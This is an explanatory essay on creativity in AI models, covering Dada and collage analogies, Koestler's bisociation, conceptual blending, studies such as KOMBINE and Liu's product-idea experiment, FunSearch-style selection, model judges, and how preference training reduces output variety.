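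Human collage artists work with larger pieces and know what they are. A scrap of newspaper in a collage keeps its headline and date, and the artist can use the viewer's recognition of it as newspaper. A patch a few pixels wide has no such meaning. It may be a slight change from light grey to dark grey that would fit a sleeve or a church tower equally well. In Lévi-Strauss's terms, it is hardly pre-constrained, except in which patches can go next to it.

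The Surrealist Max Ernst cut up nineteenth-century engravings and gave men the heads of birds. The joins are neat and the style is uniform, so every small area looks right and only the whole is impossible. The same is true of the three-legged trousers. But Ernst made his pictures impossible on purpose and relied on viewers knowing that men don't have birds' heads, while the network produced the third leg because nothing in its late stages tracked the number of legs.

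Some artists have chosen to give up this sort of control. In *Latent-surrealism*, Horvath (2026) compares pictures made with AI to Surrealism and its predecessor Dada, the anti-rational art movement that began in Zurich in 1916. The Dadaist Tristan Tzara's instructions for making a poem were to cut a newspaper into single words, shake them in a bag, and copy them out in the order they emerge. Random static has a similar role in a diffusion model. However, Tzara's method joins meaningful words without making them fit together, while the model fits together patches that have little meaning of their own. Dada's use of chance was also a protest against the rational order that Dadaists blamed for the First World War, and a reader who knows this finds meaning in the jumbled words that the procedure alone did not give them.

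One of Horvath's case studies suggests that a model that learns only how its pieces look can miss what they are for. The architect Matias del Campo designed his *Deep House* of 2022 with an older kind of image model, trained on more than 2,000 house plans. Its plans look ordinary at first glance but turn out to be strange. Del Campo attributes this to the model's inability to understand architecture as something people live in and find meaning in, but he wanted the strangeness and based the design on it. The same arrangement of rooms would be a mistake if a family had asked for a house, so only someone who knows what the plan is for can tell whether it is a mistake.

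The designer Hassan Ragab asked image models for buildings in ancient Egyptian and Islamic traditions. According to Horvath, the models distorted the buildings or made them look more like Western types, which are more common in the training data. A collagist with too few pictures of Egyptian buildings could notice the gap and look for more, whereas a diffusion model fills it with whatever is nearest in its training. In this case Ragab noticed the gap and made the distortion the subject of his work.

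Creative Bloq similarly objects that finding a point between training pictures is not the same as having something to say. It cites Monet, who painted Rouen Cathedral about thirty times because he wanted to see how changing light altered a single subject. The mathematics of diffusion cannot resolve this objection because it explains only how a new picture arises, not why anyone would want it. A model could easily produce thirty pictures of the cathedral in different lights, but someone would have to ask for the same subject each time.

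## Joining distant ideas: analogies, blends and new combinations

When Ernst put a bird's head on a man in a collage, he combined two ideas. Researchers can test a language model on this kind of combination by asking it what a blue whale has in common with a mattress, or what a cross between opera and documentary film would be like. Most of their tests come from theories of how people combine ideas.

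### Bisociation

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), Arthur Koestler argued that jokes, scientific discoveries and works of art share one underlying pattern, which he called bisociation. In routine thinking, a person stays within a single frame of reference, a set of habits and rules that belong together. Bisociation connects two frames that the person normally keeps apart. Koestler describes the idea where the frames meet as vibrating "on two different wavelengths" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2013).

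The riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" is a small example. "Sneakers" means a kind of shoe in one frame and people who sneak about in another, and neither meaning is funny without the other. Archimedes is one of Koestler's examples from science. In the traditional story, he needed the volume of a crown to find out whether it was pure gold, but he couldn't melt it down. He had often seen the water rise when he got into his bath, but he had thought of that as part of washing, not as a way to measure volume.

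Mednick also valued remote links, but a link can be remote without joining two frames. Someone who says "quasar" after "shoe" has linked distant ideas without discovering anything. Koestler wrote in *The Act of Creation* that the creative act "uncovers, selects, reshuffles, combines, synthesizes" facts, ideas and skills that already exist. So he would have accepted that models recombine existing material, and asked whether they bring together frames that are usually separate.

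### A blend, step by step

Koestler's theory explains less about what happens after the frames meet. Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner gave a more detailed account, which they called conceptual blending. In *Conceptual Integration Networks* (1998), they described it, like analogy, as a general mental operation. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (2003) describes it using four "mental spaces", small packages of ideas that people put together as they think or talk. Two are inputs, the third (the generic space) holds the structure the inputs share, and the fourth (the blend) takes only some parts of each input.

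Grady, Oakley and Coulson, in *Blending and Metaphor*, apply this to the insult "This surgeon is a butcher". The generic space contains a person using a sharp instrument on another being. The other three spaces look roughly like this:

| | Surgery | Butchery | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is cutting | surgeon | butcher | one person who is both |
| Who or what is cut | patient | animal | patient |
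| Place | operating room | abattoir | operating room |
| Aim | to heal | to get meat | to heal |
| Method | surgery | butchery | butchery |
| Is the person competent? | yes | yes | no |

The idea of incompetence in the last row didn't come from surgery, and it can't have come from butchery either, because butchers are usually good at their work. Grady and colleagues explain it in three steps. Composition puts the selected parts together, which gives a scene with a butcher's methods and a surgeon's aim. Completion then fills in the scene from memory. People know what sort of person uses methods that are hopeless for the aim, so they infer that this surgeon is incompetent or malicious. Finally, in elaboration, people imagine how the scene continues, for instance with the butcher packaging the patient's tissue as cold cuts.

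Grady and colleagues grant that most listeners may now understand "butcher" simply as a word for a clumsy person. But they also imagine an apprentice butcher who cuts meat too slowly and timidly, and an observer who remarks, "He's not a butcher, he's a surgeon." Here "surgeon," normally a compliment, is an insult, and most listeners would have to work that out on the spot.

Blending theorists call a feature like the surgeon's incompetence emergent because it is in the blend but in neither input. The listener still supplied it from general knowledge about people and their work. A blend is therefore recombination plus inference, and critics who say that models "only recombine" need to specify whether they think models can't draw such inferences or whether they count the inferences as recombination too.

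Fauconnier and Turner attach most importance to double-scope blends, which they consider a powerful source of human creativity. Such a blend takes essential structure from two inputs that are organised differently. The surgeon example seems to qualify, because it takes a method from one input and an aim from the other.

The psychologist Raymond Gibbs objected in 2000 that blending theory is a framework with no single hypothesis that an experiment could test, and that a finished sentence is weak evidence about the mental steps that produced it. The second objection also applies to machines. A language model can write the insult about the surgeon because the phrase is common in its training text, so a test has to use pairs of ideas that nobody is likely to have blended before.

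### Random pairs

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues built a test of this kind, called KOMBINE. They collected 283 well-known things from 21 fields, such as penicillin, Franz Kafka and the umbrella, and paired them at random across fields. Using three tasks, they tested 75 people and 35 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on these pairs.

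In an association task, the answer is a chain of true statements linking two things. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way in four steps: radio aired the song "Vincent", the song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and the swirls in that painting depict the Milky Way.

In the analogy task, the participant gives two chains that have the same relations in the same order. Claude Fable 5 compared a blue whale with a mattress. The whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and the mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on flakes of skin. The participant then finds something on one side that has no counterpart on the other and invents the missing counterpart. Mattresses have vacuum cleaners, so the model invented a drone that removes barnacles from whales.

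To blend two things, the participant names an abstract structure they share, describes a new concept that combines them, and adds at least one property that neither had. Claude Opus 4.5 blended Adam Smith with bacteria to make a "market colony". It described the shared structure as independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control. One of the emergent properties it claimed was that the colony's practices spread contagiously. This is a weaker case of emergence than the incompetent surgeon, because bacteria are best known for contagion.

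### The scores and the people

The researchers score answers for usefulness, surprise and originality. On the association task, for example,

$$\text{score} = \frac{U + S + O}{3}$$

where $U$ is 1 if every statement in the chain is true and 0 otherwise, $S$ is the average semantic distance between neighbouring ideas in the chain, and $O$ measures how far the ideas and relations that the participant added lie from the most similar ones in other answers to the same item. If $U$ is 0, the researchers set $S$ and $O$ to 0 as well. A true chain with a surprise of 0.7 and an originality of 0.3 scores 0.67, and the same chain with one false link scores nothing. Analogy and blending follow the same principle, with extra marks for the invention.

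People scored 13.7 out of 100 overall, while the models ranged from 17.4 for Microsoft's small Phi-4 to 55.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People beat a model on a single task in only two cases, Kimi K2 at analogy and Phi-4 at blending.

Invalid answers always count as zero, so dividing the originality score by the share of valid answers roughly measures how original the valid answers were. The table shows the result for the people and for the top model on each task (Claude Opus 4.6 for association and analogy, GPT-5.6 Sol for blending).

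| Task | Valid answers: people | Valid answers: average model | Valid answers: top model | Originality when valid: people | Originality when valid: top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 22% | 59% | 77% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Analogy | 33% | 53% | 87% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blending | 13% | 43% | 83% | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from people's failure to find valid combinations. When people did produce a valid answer, it was about as original as the top model's, or slightly more so. This comparison is loose, because the researchers measured people's originality against other people's answers and models' against other models'. Still, the result doesn't suggest that models' combinations are more original than people's.

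Much of this failure on the association task may come from a lack of knowledge. Someone who gets each link right 80% of the time will correctly complete a chain of four links only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), while someone who is right 95% of the time will do so 81% of the time. A language model has been trained on text about Kafka, penicillin and plate tectonics, but most people know little about at least one of them. This could also explain why analogy was easier than association for people but harder for models.

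The researchers recruited 120 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 75 after screening out those who seemed to have used AI. Each person did fifteen items, and a skipped item scored zero. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that scientists and artists might do better. The examples that made combinational creativity famous, such as Bohr's atom, come from people who knew both frames unusually well and worked on one problem for years, rather than being given a pair such as a blue whale and a mattress.

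The judging is another reason for caution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, decided whether the factual statements were true, and it was instructed to accept any plausible relationship, even one it couldn't verify. Models are very good at writing obscure, plausible statements, so this probably helped them more than it helped people. A panel of three language models judged the blends and the inventions that came from the analogies. One of the paper's authors rated 60 of these without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed with the panel's majority 66% of the time, or 75% when the panel was unanimous.

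The models were weakest at finding the shared structure for a blend. They found a valid one 43% of the time on average, but when they did, they described a coherent blend 97% of the time. Asked to blend photosynthesis with bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass of carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes bread but not photosynthesis. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model whose answer passed. It proposed an activating agent that makes an inert substance "rise" into a structured, energy-rich product. It isn't obvious what rises in photosynthesis, which shows how much these results depend on the judges.

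People found blending hardest too. Schapiro and colleagues suggest a reason that would apply to both people and models. An analogy describes one thing using a structure that another already has, while a blend needs a new description that is general enough to cover both things but specific enough to be useful.

The answers also differed in content. Models more often named people and places, such as Galileo and London, and linked them through acts like writing, naming and studying. People more often used everyday objects, states and feelings, such as "rock" and "happiness", and linked them with verbs of movement or being, such as "leads to" and "is". Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, but they are in the direction one would expect if the models' associations come mostly from text. A person and a model working together might therefore produce a wider range of associations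 than either would alone, though the study didn't test this.

### Inventions that several models made

The 35 models generated 2,070 concepts, and Schapiro and colleagues checked how often different models produced similar ones. They counted two properties as the same if their embeddings were more similar than those of 99% of all property pairs. By this measure, 19.9% of the concepts shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same item.

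For example, when asked to blend opera with documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash proposed "docu-opera". Both included archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. *The Cave*, a 1993 stage work by the composer Steve Reich and the video artist Beryl Korot, had already done much the same, building its music on the speech of people in filmed interviews. The models may have drawn on it or reached the idea independently. KOMBINE's originality score can't distinguish between the two, because it compares an answer only with other answers in the study.

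Nearly all of the overlap was in blends. Of these, 37.3% shared two properties with another model's blend, compared with 2.6% of inventions by analogy. This is probably because a model making an analogy can choose which chain to build and what to carry across, whereas most of a blend follows from what the two inputs have in common. Pairs of models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as pairs from different companies, although OpenAI's models overlapped slightly less with one another than with other companies' models.

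The count covers only models, so it doesn't show whether people would arrive at the same idea less often. Human inventors also arrive at the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. But 35 people would have had different educations, while the models learned from largely similar text. The models also resemble one another in tasks that don't involve blending.

### Handing over a distant idea

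KOMBINE tests whether people and models can join two given things, but inventors usually start with one thing and have to find the other. After a walk in 1941, the Swiss engineer George de Mestral looked at burrs from his dog's fur under a microscope and got the idea for Velcro from their tiny hooks. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this kind of chance connection deliberately.

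In one study, 140 people and seven models proposed new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a car and a sofa. For half of the ideas, each product came with a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus, a pickle or a symphony orchestra, and the participant had to name a property of the source and turn it into a feature of the product. For the other half, the participant had no source and instead identified a user need and proposed a solution. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3.

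This produced 2,800 ideas, half from people and half from models. The researchers had o3 rewrite all of them as short product descriptions, so that style and length would not reveal which were human. Then about a thousand other people rated them from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they were worth investing in. Human raters were important because, as Liu and colleagues point out, language models tend to favour machine-written text when judging. This is a further reason to be careful with KOMBINE's results.

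The random source raised people's average originality from 2.57 to 2.93. On average, it didn't help the models, which even without it were already more original than people. With a source, o3 averaged 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.76. Llama 3.3 averaged 3.02, which was not reliably higher than people's average.

People and models both produced more original ideas when the paired concepts were more distant. Pairing an octopus with a car, for example, led to more original ideas than pairing a sneaker with a sofa, which mostly led to ideas for softer sneakers. People gained from almost any source. The models as a group did slightly worse with a source than without one across all pairs, but not when the researchers excluded the closest fifth. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained nothing across all pairs, 0.12 points on the more distant half, and 0.24 points on the most distant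 tenth.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps only if it leads the participant to ideas they wouldn't have had anyway. A person thinking about backpacks stays close to backpacks, so even an unrelated source such as a cactus helps, whereas a model already draws on a wide range of ideas. This explains the average result well, but not why the two best models gained most from distant sources. If they had simply been trained on more text, they should have needed the help less. The researchers think those models may be better at using a distant idea once they have it, which would be a separate skill from finding one.

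People's most original ideas were about as original as the models'. One person, given a tornado and a smartphone, imagined a lost phone whose fans spin up a cyclone that carries it back to its owner. But when people worked from a source, the most original tenth of their ideas scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness than the most original tenth of the models' ideas. An extreme example was a pickle-inspired desk that is green, smells of vinegar and leaks juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

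The likely reason is that people and models used different features of the source. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint. A model proposed adding tiny capsules of brine to the paint to seal scratches and prevent rust. The first idea copies the pickle's appearance, while the second borrows brine's role as a preservative. Psychologists call these surface and structural mappings, and have known for decades that surface likeness easily distracts adults. Liu, the lead author, took all 1,400 ideas that used a source and rated them on a scale from surface to structural. The models' ideas clustered at the structural end, while most of the human ideas were at the surface end. Among the human ideas, the more structural ones were clearly more useful but hardly more original.

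In Koestler's terms, a pickle-green car is barely a bisociation, because it takes the pickle's colour without the frame that colour came from. By this standard, the models in Liu's study did better than the people. The earlier finding by Saakyan and colleagues favoured people, since unusual expressions suited their context less well in open models' text but not in human writing. The two results are compatible, because writers can discard an expression that doesn't fit, while Liu's volunteers had to invent something for every pair.

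Liu and colleagues tested whether low effort could explain the green paint by telling several models to answer like a lazy person. The answers got shorter but remained mostly structural. When the researchers told them to answer like an artist who attends to how things look and feel, the models proposed pickle-green cars too. So the models can make surface mappings but don't by default. The researchers think people and models differ because most people have seen and eaten pickles far more often than they have read about how pickling works, whereas a model's knowledge of pickles comes mainly from text. They add that this kind of broad knowledge suits product design, but that poetry, humour and visual art may depend more on the sensory associations that made the human ideas impractical.

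### Why predicting the next word may be a poor way to plan

Neither study shows how a model arrives at a combination, and it is hard to tell whether a combination is new when the model was trained on most of the internet. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by inventing tiny worlds in which they knew every fact and every training example.

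The riddle about spies and sneakers comes from their paper. The riddle's writer presumably thought of "sneakers" first and then looked for two things that lead to it, although "sneakers" comes last in the riddle. Their sibling task has the same form. It uses a set of parents, each with its own children, all represented by meaningless symbols. The model trains on triples of two children followed by their shared parent, in the same order as "shoes, spies, sneakers", but never receives the full list of families. It then has to produce new triples that follow the same pattern. In the harder triangle task, it has to find three symbols that are all linked to one another.

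Nagarajan and colleagues intend these two tasks to represent Boden's combinational creativity, and two others to represent exploratory creativity. In the exploratory tasks, the model writes a scrambled list of links that a reader could rearrange into a single closed circle in one task and a single line in the other. An output counts as new only if the arrangement is different. Changing the symbols isn't enough, just as changing the names doesn't make a detective story new.

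The score for all four tasks is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of different outputs that fit the pattern and are not in the training data}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 triples, of which 50 are copies of training examples and 20 don't fit the pattern. If the remaining 30 include 10 repeats, the score is 0.2.

Ordinary next-token training creates a shortcut on the sibling task. The parent comes last, so when the model predicts it, the model has already seen both children and only has to name the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Because of the shortcut, the model gets no practice at choosing a parent in advance, and has to learn each ordered pair of siblings as though it were a separate fact. With 10 parents and 100 children each,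 there are 1,000 parent-child links but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model can still learn the task, but it needs far more examples, and with too few it mostly repeats the ones it was trained on.

Putting the parent first in every triple would largely remove the difficulty. But no order helps with the triangles, circles and lines, because each part depends on all the others.

The researchers therefore tried training methods in which the model can't see the earlier part of the answer. Teacherless training replaces the answer's tokens with dummy tokens, and the model has to predict all the correct ones at once. For Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, mixing this with ordinary training raised scores nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks and greatly reduced copying. A small diffusion model for text, which fills in all the tokens together over several steps, scored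 up to five times as high as an ordinary model of similar size. Teacherless training helped the small ordinary models little or not at all, probably because it is harder to learn from.

### Putting the randomness first

The paper's second proposal, seed-conditioning, is an alternative to temperature sampling, which adds randomness one token at a time. Nagarajan and colleagues put a string of random characters, or seed, before every training example, then gave the trained model new seeds to start from. Although the seeds were unrelated to the examples, the model learned to turn different seeds into different answers. It did so even when the program always took the most probable token, so that the seed was the only source of randomness. In these tests, seeds worked about as well as temperature and sometimes better.

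The researchers don't understand why, but they speculate that a seed lets the model settle on one idea at the start. Without a seed, the model has to keep many possible ideas open and work out at every step what each would make likely next. For the smaller model, part of the advantage on the sibling and triangle tasks depended on top-k sampling.

These results do not settle how current language models would perform, because the models in the experiments had at most 2 billion parameters and the worlds contained only symbols. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between training methods to shrink as the training data grows. When they tried teacherless training on news summaries, the larger models' summaries became only slightly more varied on one dataset and not consistently more varied on another.

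They also argue that minimal tasks are most informative when a method fails, since a method that can't do the simple task will fail at the complex one. This seems too strong for models that write working notes. Such a model can start with the parent by writing "sneakers" in its notes, then look for two things that lead to it, and only then write the riddle. The researchers reply that listing candidates won't work when there are too many. That may be true of the hardest combinations, but the best models in KOMBINE found valid blends for most random pairs, so the difficulty can clearly be overcome in many cases. The most transferable result from the toy tasks is their explanation of why a model might copy or repeat itself when it has to commit to an opening before choosing an ending.

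Researchers have already applied seeds to large models in a simpler form. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) both prompt a model to base its choices on a random string. This needs no special training, but it leaves the model to determine how a meaningless string should affect, say, the plot of a story. A random source of inspiration, like the pickle in Liu's study, avoids this problem because it already means something.

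*ConlangCrafter* (2025), a system that uses large models to invent languages, makes random choices in ordinary code before the model starts writing. For example, the code might randomly choose whether the verb comes before the object, and the model then describes a language with that word order. At a temperature of 0.6, this method scored 0.60 for diversity and 0.43 for consistency. To get nearly as much diversity from temperature alone, the researchers had to raise it to about 1.4, and consistency fell to 0.34. Making random choices before the model writes therefore preserved consistency better than raising the temperature, at least in a field where linguists had already worked out which features can vary.

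## Selecting among ideas, and why models' outputs resemble one another

Random starting points give a model more to choose from, but most random combinations are worthless, so something has to pick out the few that aren't. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought this selection was the essential part of invention, which he described as "discernment, choice." In his essay *Mathematical Creation* (1908), he wrote that anyone could make new combinations of mathematical facts, but that most would be of no interest, and that to create is to make the small minority that are useful.

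### Variation and selection

Poincaré believed that inventors consciously examine only the combinations they have already selected unconsciously, by a feeling for elegance. He compared the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier exam. During a break from his work on a new class of functions, a key idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. He felt certain of it at once but checked the proof later. He also admitted that such flashes are sometimes wrong, and that the wrong ones would usually have been elegant if they had been true. Ideas selected for their elegance therefore still have to pass the stricter test of proof.

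The psychologist Donald Campbell turned this into a general theory in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He argued that gaining new knowledge requires a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those selected. Natural selection has the same three parts. People can try out possibilities in imagination, which takes much less effort than trying them in the world. Campbell called the variations "blind" because they come without advance knowledge of which will succeed, but they need not be equally probable. The word still describes a language model poorly, since training has already made sensible continuations far more probable than senseless ones. It is also a poor description of a chemist's guesses, and critics of Campbell have often objected that experts' ideas are well aimed.

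Generating ideas and judging them seem to be different mental activities. In 2012 Melissa Ellamil and colleagues had art students design book covers inside a brain scanner, alternating between sketching ideas and evaluating them. Regions involved in memory were more active during sketching. Regions for deliberate control were more active during evaluation, as were regions usually linked to spontaneous thought. The researchers told the students when to switch, so the study can't show how often artists alternate on their own.

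Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, apply the same cycle of variation, selection and retention to people working with AI. They point out that selection happens both in an individual's work and across a population. A maker filters their own options over many passes, and people's separate choices determine which works others will see and build on.

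### What temperature does

Some selection happens each time a language model generates a token, because it picks one continuation and drops the rest. Temperature affects this choice and is often called the model's creativity setting. Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested that idea in 2024 by having a Llama 2 model write stories at different temperatures. Stories written at higher temperatures tended to be slightly more novel and, more clearly, less coherent.

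Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues got a more favourable result with GPT-4. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased its scores for naming unrelated words and made it repeat words less often across lists. Higher temperatures also increased the distance in meaning between words in its film synopses and very short stories, but not in its haiku. However, a story that wanders off its subject also has large distances between its words, so this measure could count some loss of coherence as creativity.

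Both results fit the formula for temperature. A higher setting widens the variation, but the selecting still has to happen somewhere else.

### A program as the judge

Selection works best when a computer can check the result. The standard example is FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023). One of their problems was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate has three possible values (lines may wrap around the edges). In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every selection.

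FunSearch looks for a program that builds a good set, not for the set itself. It works in a loop:

1. The researchers write a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and leave out the function that assigns the priorities.
2. The system shows a language model a couple of earlier versions of this function that did well, and asks for a better one.
3. An ordinary program runs the new version. It throws the version out if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise scores it by the size of the set it builds.
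4. The system stores the scored version in a database, from which it draws the examples for the next request.

After many repetitions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions; the largest previously known had 496. In Campbell's terms, the language model supplied the variation, the scoring program selected and the database retained. Most of what the language model wrote was useless, and the model did not evaluate any of it. The researchers contributed the problem, the scoring rule and the fixed part of the program.

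The design also guards against too much selection. If the system always built on the single best version, every new version would soon descend from the same ancestor. FunSearch therefore divides its database into populations that develop independently. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each one from a good program in a surviving population.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method from one short function to whole programs, with stronger models writing the changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needed 49. The researchers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. An evaluation program again scores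 the solutions. Users can add a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but those grades only supplement the measured score.

### Models as judges of creative work

Nobody can write a scoring program for poems, so a developer who wants to automate the choice among drafts has to use a model as the judge. The model can review its own drafts, or a second model can rank them.

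The accuracy of that judge matters a lot when good drafts are rare. Suppose one draft in 20 is good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good drafts and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 45 good ones and 190 others, so only 19% of the accepted drafts are good. This is much better than the 5% before judging, but somebody still has to read all 235 to find the good ones. A program that checks cap sets accepts no false ones, which is why FunSearch could use a generator that was nearly always wrong.

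In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a motto. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which developers use in preference training to predict what people will like) and four models prompted to act as judges. The models' scores agreed less with people's when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed with one another.

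Some of that drop would occur with any judge, because when answers are nearly equal in quality, the differences between their average ratings are mostly chance. The finding about disagreement is more troubling for creative work. If half of the readers love a poem and half dislike it, its average rating is middling, and a model trained to predict a single score can't represent the division.

Models also tend to favour their own work. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment on collaborative coding in which AI raters gave inflated scores, preferred their own outputs, and couldn't tell human-guided work from machine-guided work. This is a problem for a model that reviews its own drafts, because the same weights that made a phrase probable also shape the model's judgement of it. But replacing the human selector with an AI did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions. In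 that experiment, at least, people contributed more by saying what to make than by choosing among the results.

### People as selectors

Most people who use a model do some of the selecting themselves. Youngblood and colleagues report that teams in the AI Song Contest had models produce large amounts of music, then picked out and combined the parts they wanted. Poincaré thought invention consisted of choices like these, and people who work this way make many of them themselves.

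But judging a model's ideas well may not improve a person's own work. In another study they describe, students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability produced better revisions, but accuracy in rating the model's ideas made no difference.

People don't reliably select for novelty either. On Artbreeder, a website where users make new images by remixing existing ones, researchers traced 130,882 lineages of remixes. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. Over time, the lineages drifted towards a few common themes. The image generator contributed by making some images easier to reach than others, but users decided which ones to build on.

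The poetry experiment in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found a similar preference among readers. It used a base model, which had been through pretraining only, and two versions of it that developers had trained further to be helpful. Each model wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared the poems on each topic in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and which poem they liked better. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. One of its coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one from a tuned model includes the phrase "a soothing friend".

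Readers' preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality. The study was small, with 15 poems per contest, and a base model's poem won one of the four contests for the best-liked poem. But preference training depends on this kind of judgement, so the result suggests that such training would favour pleasantness over originality.

### How preference training concentrates probability

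Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out how a mild preference for the familiar could make a model repeat itself. They assume that a rater's score for an answer has two main parts:

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \ln p_{\text{base}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is how much the rater favours typical answers. They estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may not be bias, because a typical answer could also be clearer, and a rating for correctness wouldn't reflect that.

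Preference training raises the expected score while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best possible trained model has

$$p_{\text{trained}} \propto p_{\text{base}}^{\,\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each base probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. If raters favour typical answers even slightly, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

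Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its outputs, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%, and all three metaphors are equally good. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a penalty of 0.3 makes $\gamma$ equal to 3, and a weaker penalty of 0.1 makes it 7.

| | Base model | Trained, γ = 3 | Trained, γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% | 97.1% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% | 2.7% |
| Weaver | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
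| Chance that two answers match | 38% | 64% | 94% |

No rater in this example thinks the river is a better metaphor. The slight preference for familiar wording settles every tie the same way.

The same arithmetic can make different companies' models alike. Suppose a second base model, trained on similar text, gives the three metaphors 45%, 35% and 20%. As base models, the two choose the same metaphor 37% of the time. With $\gamma$ at 7 in both, they agree 83% of the time, because each has concentrated on the answer already slightly ahead.

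Raising the temperature could restore the base model's variety, but it would also bring back some of its poor writing. Raising probabilities to the power $\gamma$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/\gamma$, so a higher temperature can counteract it. If one could apply a temperature of 3 to whole answers in the first trained model, the metaphors would return to 50%, 30% and 20%. But this would also weaken the part of training that made good answers more probable than bad ones. An answer that is 1.5 points worse, and just as typical, would go from 148 times less likely than a good one to about five times less likely.

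Supervised fine-tuning also reduces variety. In this stage, which usually comes before preference training, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of one model continue poems, and scored how different the continuations were from one another. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Most of the loss came before preference training, so a bias towards typical answers in preference data can explain only the later part.

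*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on examples does not inherently make outputs more alike either. Some models give more varied answers than the people they are supposed to imitate, and fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the human level whether its answers vary too much or too little. If so, the effect of fine-tuning on variety depends on the model and on the examples that developers choose.

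### Measuring how alike the outputs are

The simplest tests have a model choose at random. Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked to name a city.

West and Potts asked a base model and tuned models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base model leaned slightly towards 7 but came much closer to an even spread. When the models wrote sequences of ten numbers, the tuned ones usually avoided repeats. This makes a sequence look random, but a truly random sequence of that length usually contains several repeats, as the base model's did.

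Predictability is a direct disadvantage in a game. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the probabilities of the model's next move. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost, on average. The larger base model won 34% of its rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version of it won 17% and lost 67%. Readers who have seen many of a model's stories may also come to anticipate the next one, though they aren't playing against it.

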